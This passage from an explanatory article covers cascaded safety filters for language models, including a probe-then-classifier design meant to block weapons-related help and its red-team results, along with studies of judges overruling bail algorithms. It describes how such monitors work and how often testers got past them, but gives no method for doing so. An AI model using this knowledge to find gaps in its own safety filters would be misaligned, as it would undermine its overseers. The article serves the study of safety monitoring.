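The probe and Flash also make different mistakes, which a cascade requires. Each missed 8.6% of short attacks, but Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 6.7% for the rolling-window probe. Flash missed 13.5% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, while the probe missed 26.3%.

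When the probe deferred about 8% of cases to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either part alone. A cheaper version, which cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case, also had a lower error than Flash. Past a certain point, deferring more cases made the results worse, presumably because Flash was by then introducing more errors than it corrected. Pro, the larger model, was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of its reasoning. They had set Pro's reasoning to the minimum length, so this result is weak evidence about what longer reasoning would add.

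These gains are uncertain. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers used the test results to choose the best amount of deferral. They argue that this does little harm because they varied only one setting. The cost saving is much larger than any plausible measurement error, so the evidence that the cascade reduces cost is far stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

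### Anthropic's two trained stages

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that reads Claude's activations throughout every conversation. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a stronger classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for the task, reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

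This design has only one threshold for deferral, because the probe can't block anything by itself. Any score above it sends the exchange to the second stage. This works well when harmful requests are extremely rare, because most of the probe's alarms will then be false. The chemicals question might well trigger the second stage and then pass without the user noticing.

Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, so more than 99% of the exchanges sent to the second stage passed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all flagged queries. Either way, the false-positive rate can hardly be above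 0.05%, a twentieth of the 1% limit at which reasoning did badly in the Apple study.

The system uses about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier one that ran a single large classifier on every exchange. The cascade accounts for only part of that saving, because replacing the large classifier with a newer, more efficient model cut compute to a third by itself.

An intermediate version shows why the cheapness of the first stage matters so much. It also had two stages, but its first stage was a language model a third the size of the second, and it sent on about 10% of traffic. Relative to running the second stage on everything, its cost was

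1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. A probe costs almost nothing, so the new system's relative cost is about 0.055, nearly eight times less. An operator who put even a fairly small language model in front of a large one would spend most of the money on messages that never reach the large one.

Anthropic also paid people to try to get past the system, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Testers of the intermediate version had found five in 569,000. At the earlier rate, testers would have found one or two in 198,000 attempts, so the new system may be no more robust than the one before it. This is still a good result, because the new system was much cheaper and about as hard to beat.

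Combining the scores made the system more accurate as well as cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues tested pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 past attempts to obtain dangerous information. The Haiku classifier stopped more of them when paired with the probe than when paired with the smaller language model, although the smaller model costs far more to run. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the smaller model's did. All three were trained on similar data, but the probe uses Claude's internal activations while the other two use only the text.

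Both stages are trained classifiers that don't write out their reasoning. The system is therefore good evidence for cascades and for combining filters that take different inputs, but it doesn't show that a reasoning model makes a good second stage.

### Stages that make the same mistakes

A cascade outperforms both of its stages only if they misclassify different messages. Suppose each stage classifies 80% of messages correctly. The table compares stages whose errors are unrelated with stages that share four fifths of their errors.

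| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 76% |
| Only the first stage right | 16% | 4% |
| Only the second stage right | 16% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 16% |
| Best possible cascade | 96% | 84% |

The best possible cascade uses the correct answer whenever its two stages disagree, so it fails only when both are wrong. Real cascades fall far short of this. If the errors are mostly shared, even a perfect cascade gains only four points, and deferring more messages or choosing better thresholds can't raise that limit.

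Rao and Callison-Burch found errors of this kind when they paired a decision model, Jev, with language models. Their grading test covered 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts, with human ratings as the correct answers. They compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors on criteria with graded levels with the answers of three fast commercial language models on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If the errors had been unrelated, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer on similar items.

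More reasoning didn't help. At high reasoning effort, the language models repeated 97.2% of the confident errors. Larger models from the same companies repeated 94.8%.

Rao and Callison-Burch then used the recorded verdicts to work out how cascades would have performed. Even when they chose the threshold using the test answers, no cascade with Jev first and a fast language model second beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. In the main experiment, when they chose the threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the cascade beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 points and did worse on six of the nine sets of texts.

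These cascades failed mainly on the messages they kept, which were the ones where Jev was most confident. A cascade can beat the language model only on kept messages where Jev is right and the language model is wrong. On each set with graded criteria, the best cascade had at most 14 such judgments. The cascades also kept Jev's confident errors, but deferring those would rarely have helped because the language models would almost always have made the same errors. Jev's confidence was also only a moderate guide to its errors. On six of the seven graded sets, a correct verdict had higher confidence than an incorrect one between 57% and 70% of the time, and on the seventh, confidence did no better than chance.

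Still, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half the cost on seven of the nine sets.

The language models also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by Decider, a second decision model from another company. Cascades that started with Decider gained at most 1.7 points when a fast language model came second, partly because Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets.

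Some of these shared errors may come from doubtful human labels rather than model mistakes. On the sets where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. When two models' answers both differ from a doubtful label, the models appear to make the same mistake. The models could also make the same errors because they were all given the same criteria, which omitted some conventions that the human raters may have followed.

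That last possibility matters for safety filters. Neither the language models nor the decision models in this experiment were fitted to labels for each task, so their errors had similar causes. A classifier trained on an operator's own labels and a reasoning model that reads the operator's policy use different information, so their errors may overlap less. The Gemini cascade is closer to that setup, and it did somewhat better than either of its parts alone.

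Shared errors also limit what an operator can gain by averaging two scores, as Anthropic does. Suppose two filters are equally good, and the random parts of their scores have a correlation of ρ. The average keeps the same gap between harmful and harmless messages, but its spread shrinks, so the gap relative to the spread grows by a factor of

√( 2 / (1 + ρ) )

With ρ = 0.7 the improvement is about 8%, and with ρ = 0.4 it is about 20%. These correlations come from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), in which people and neural networks identified the objects in 4,800 noisy photographs. The correlation between scores was about 0.7 for two people or two networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network. Pairing a person with a network therefore often beat pairing two people or two networks. It didn't always when the network was much weaker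 than the person, because a very different opinion helps little if it is usually wrong.

This may explain why averaging one model's scores with and without reasoning improved safety filtering so little in the Apple study. Both scores come from the same model, with the same knowledge and gaps.

### Judges who can overrule an algorithm

In the human version of a cascade, an expert sees a formula's recommendation and can overrule it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought experts would overrule it too often. American courts have since tested the idea on a large scale. Many give bail judges a risk score but leave the decision to the judge.

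Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age and earlier convictions, much as Burgess's tally did, and recommends releasing or detaining them until trial. The judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

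A judge may overrule the algorithm because they prefer to release more people, which isn't a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared the number of those people who missed a court date or were arrested again with the estimated number if the judge had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

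The second number is hard to find because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released many defendants like those whom stricter judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to overrule at random. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. In terms of the cascade formula, most judges spoiled more of the algorithm's decisions than they fixed.

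Ten percent of 62 judges is only about six people, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those six reliably. The court therefore couldn't easily let only the better judges overrule the algorithm. For the same reason, *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the evidence on what sets the better judges apart as suggestive.

The two groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way and overruled it about equally often, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from court staff, such as a threat to a victim. These judges' release rate also fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial,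 according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Both groups had similar years of experience, which fits Grove's finding that experience made little difference to how clinicians fared against formulas.

These results support the old warning about broken legs but also qualify it. A few judges could tell useful extra facts from distracting ones, so it is possible, though rare, to overrule a formula well.

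A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the study. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. The judge disagreed with the tool in about 30% of cases, and seeing its recommendation didn't make the decisions significantly more accurate. Following the tool every time would have imposed cash bail more often on people who wouldn't have been arrested again. So would following Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the same facts about each defendant.

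But the tool recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, and any stricter rule will produce more false alarms. Unlike Angelova and colleagues, Ben-Michael and colleagues didn't compare the two at the same level of strictness. They found no clear difference in how many risky defendants each would have released. So the trial shows that the tool was too strict for anyone who worries about unnecessary bail, but not that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The results are provisional, since they come from about 40% of the trial's cases.

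Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments on many tasks other than safety filtering. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. On average, the combination did better than the person alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

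The average hides a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks and found both patterns:

| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
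| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. People who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews had no good basis for deciding when to disagree with the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

If reasoning models behave similarly, a reasoning model should overrule a trained classifier only where it performs better, for example when a new rule applies. Each filter's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the messages that the first stage would pass to the second.

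*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, found that combinations did somewhat better when participants learned whether their decisions had been right. Explanations seemed to help when people also got this feedback and to hurt when they didn't. The evidence is tentative because few of the experiments gave feedback and the reanalysis didn't test these effects directly. But it suggests that people who review a filter's decisions need to learn whether their past corrections were right. Moderators rarely have an outcome to check, so this feedback usually has to come from a second person who knows the policy.
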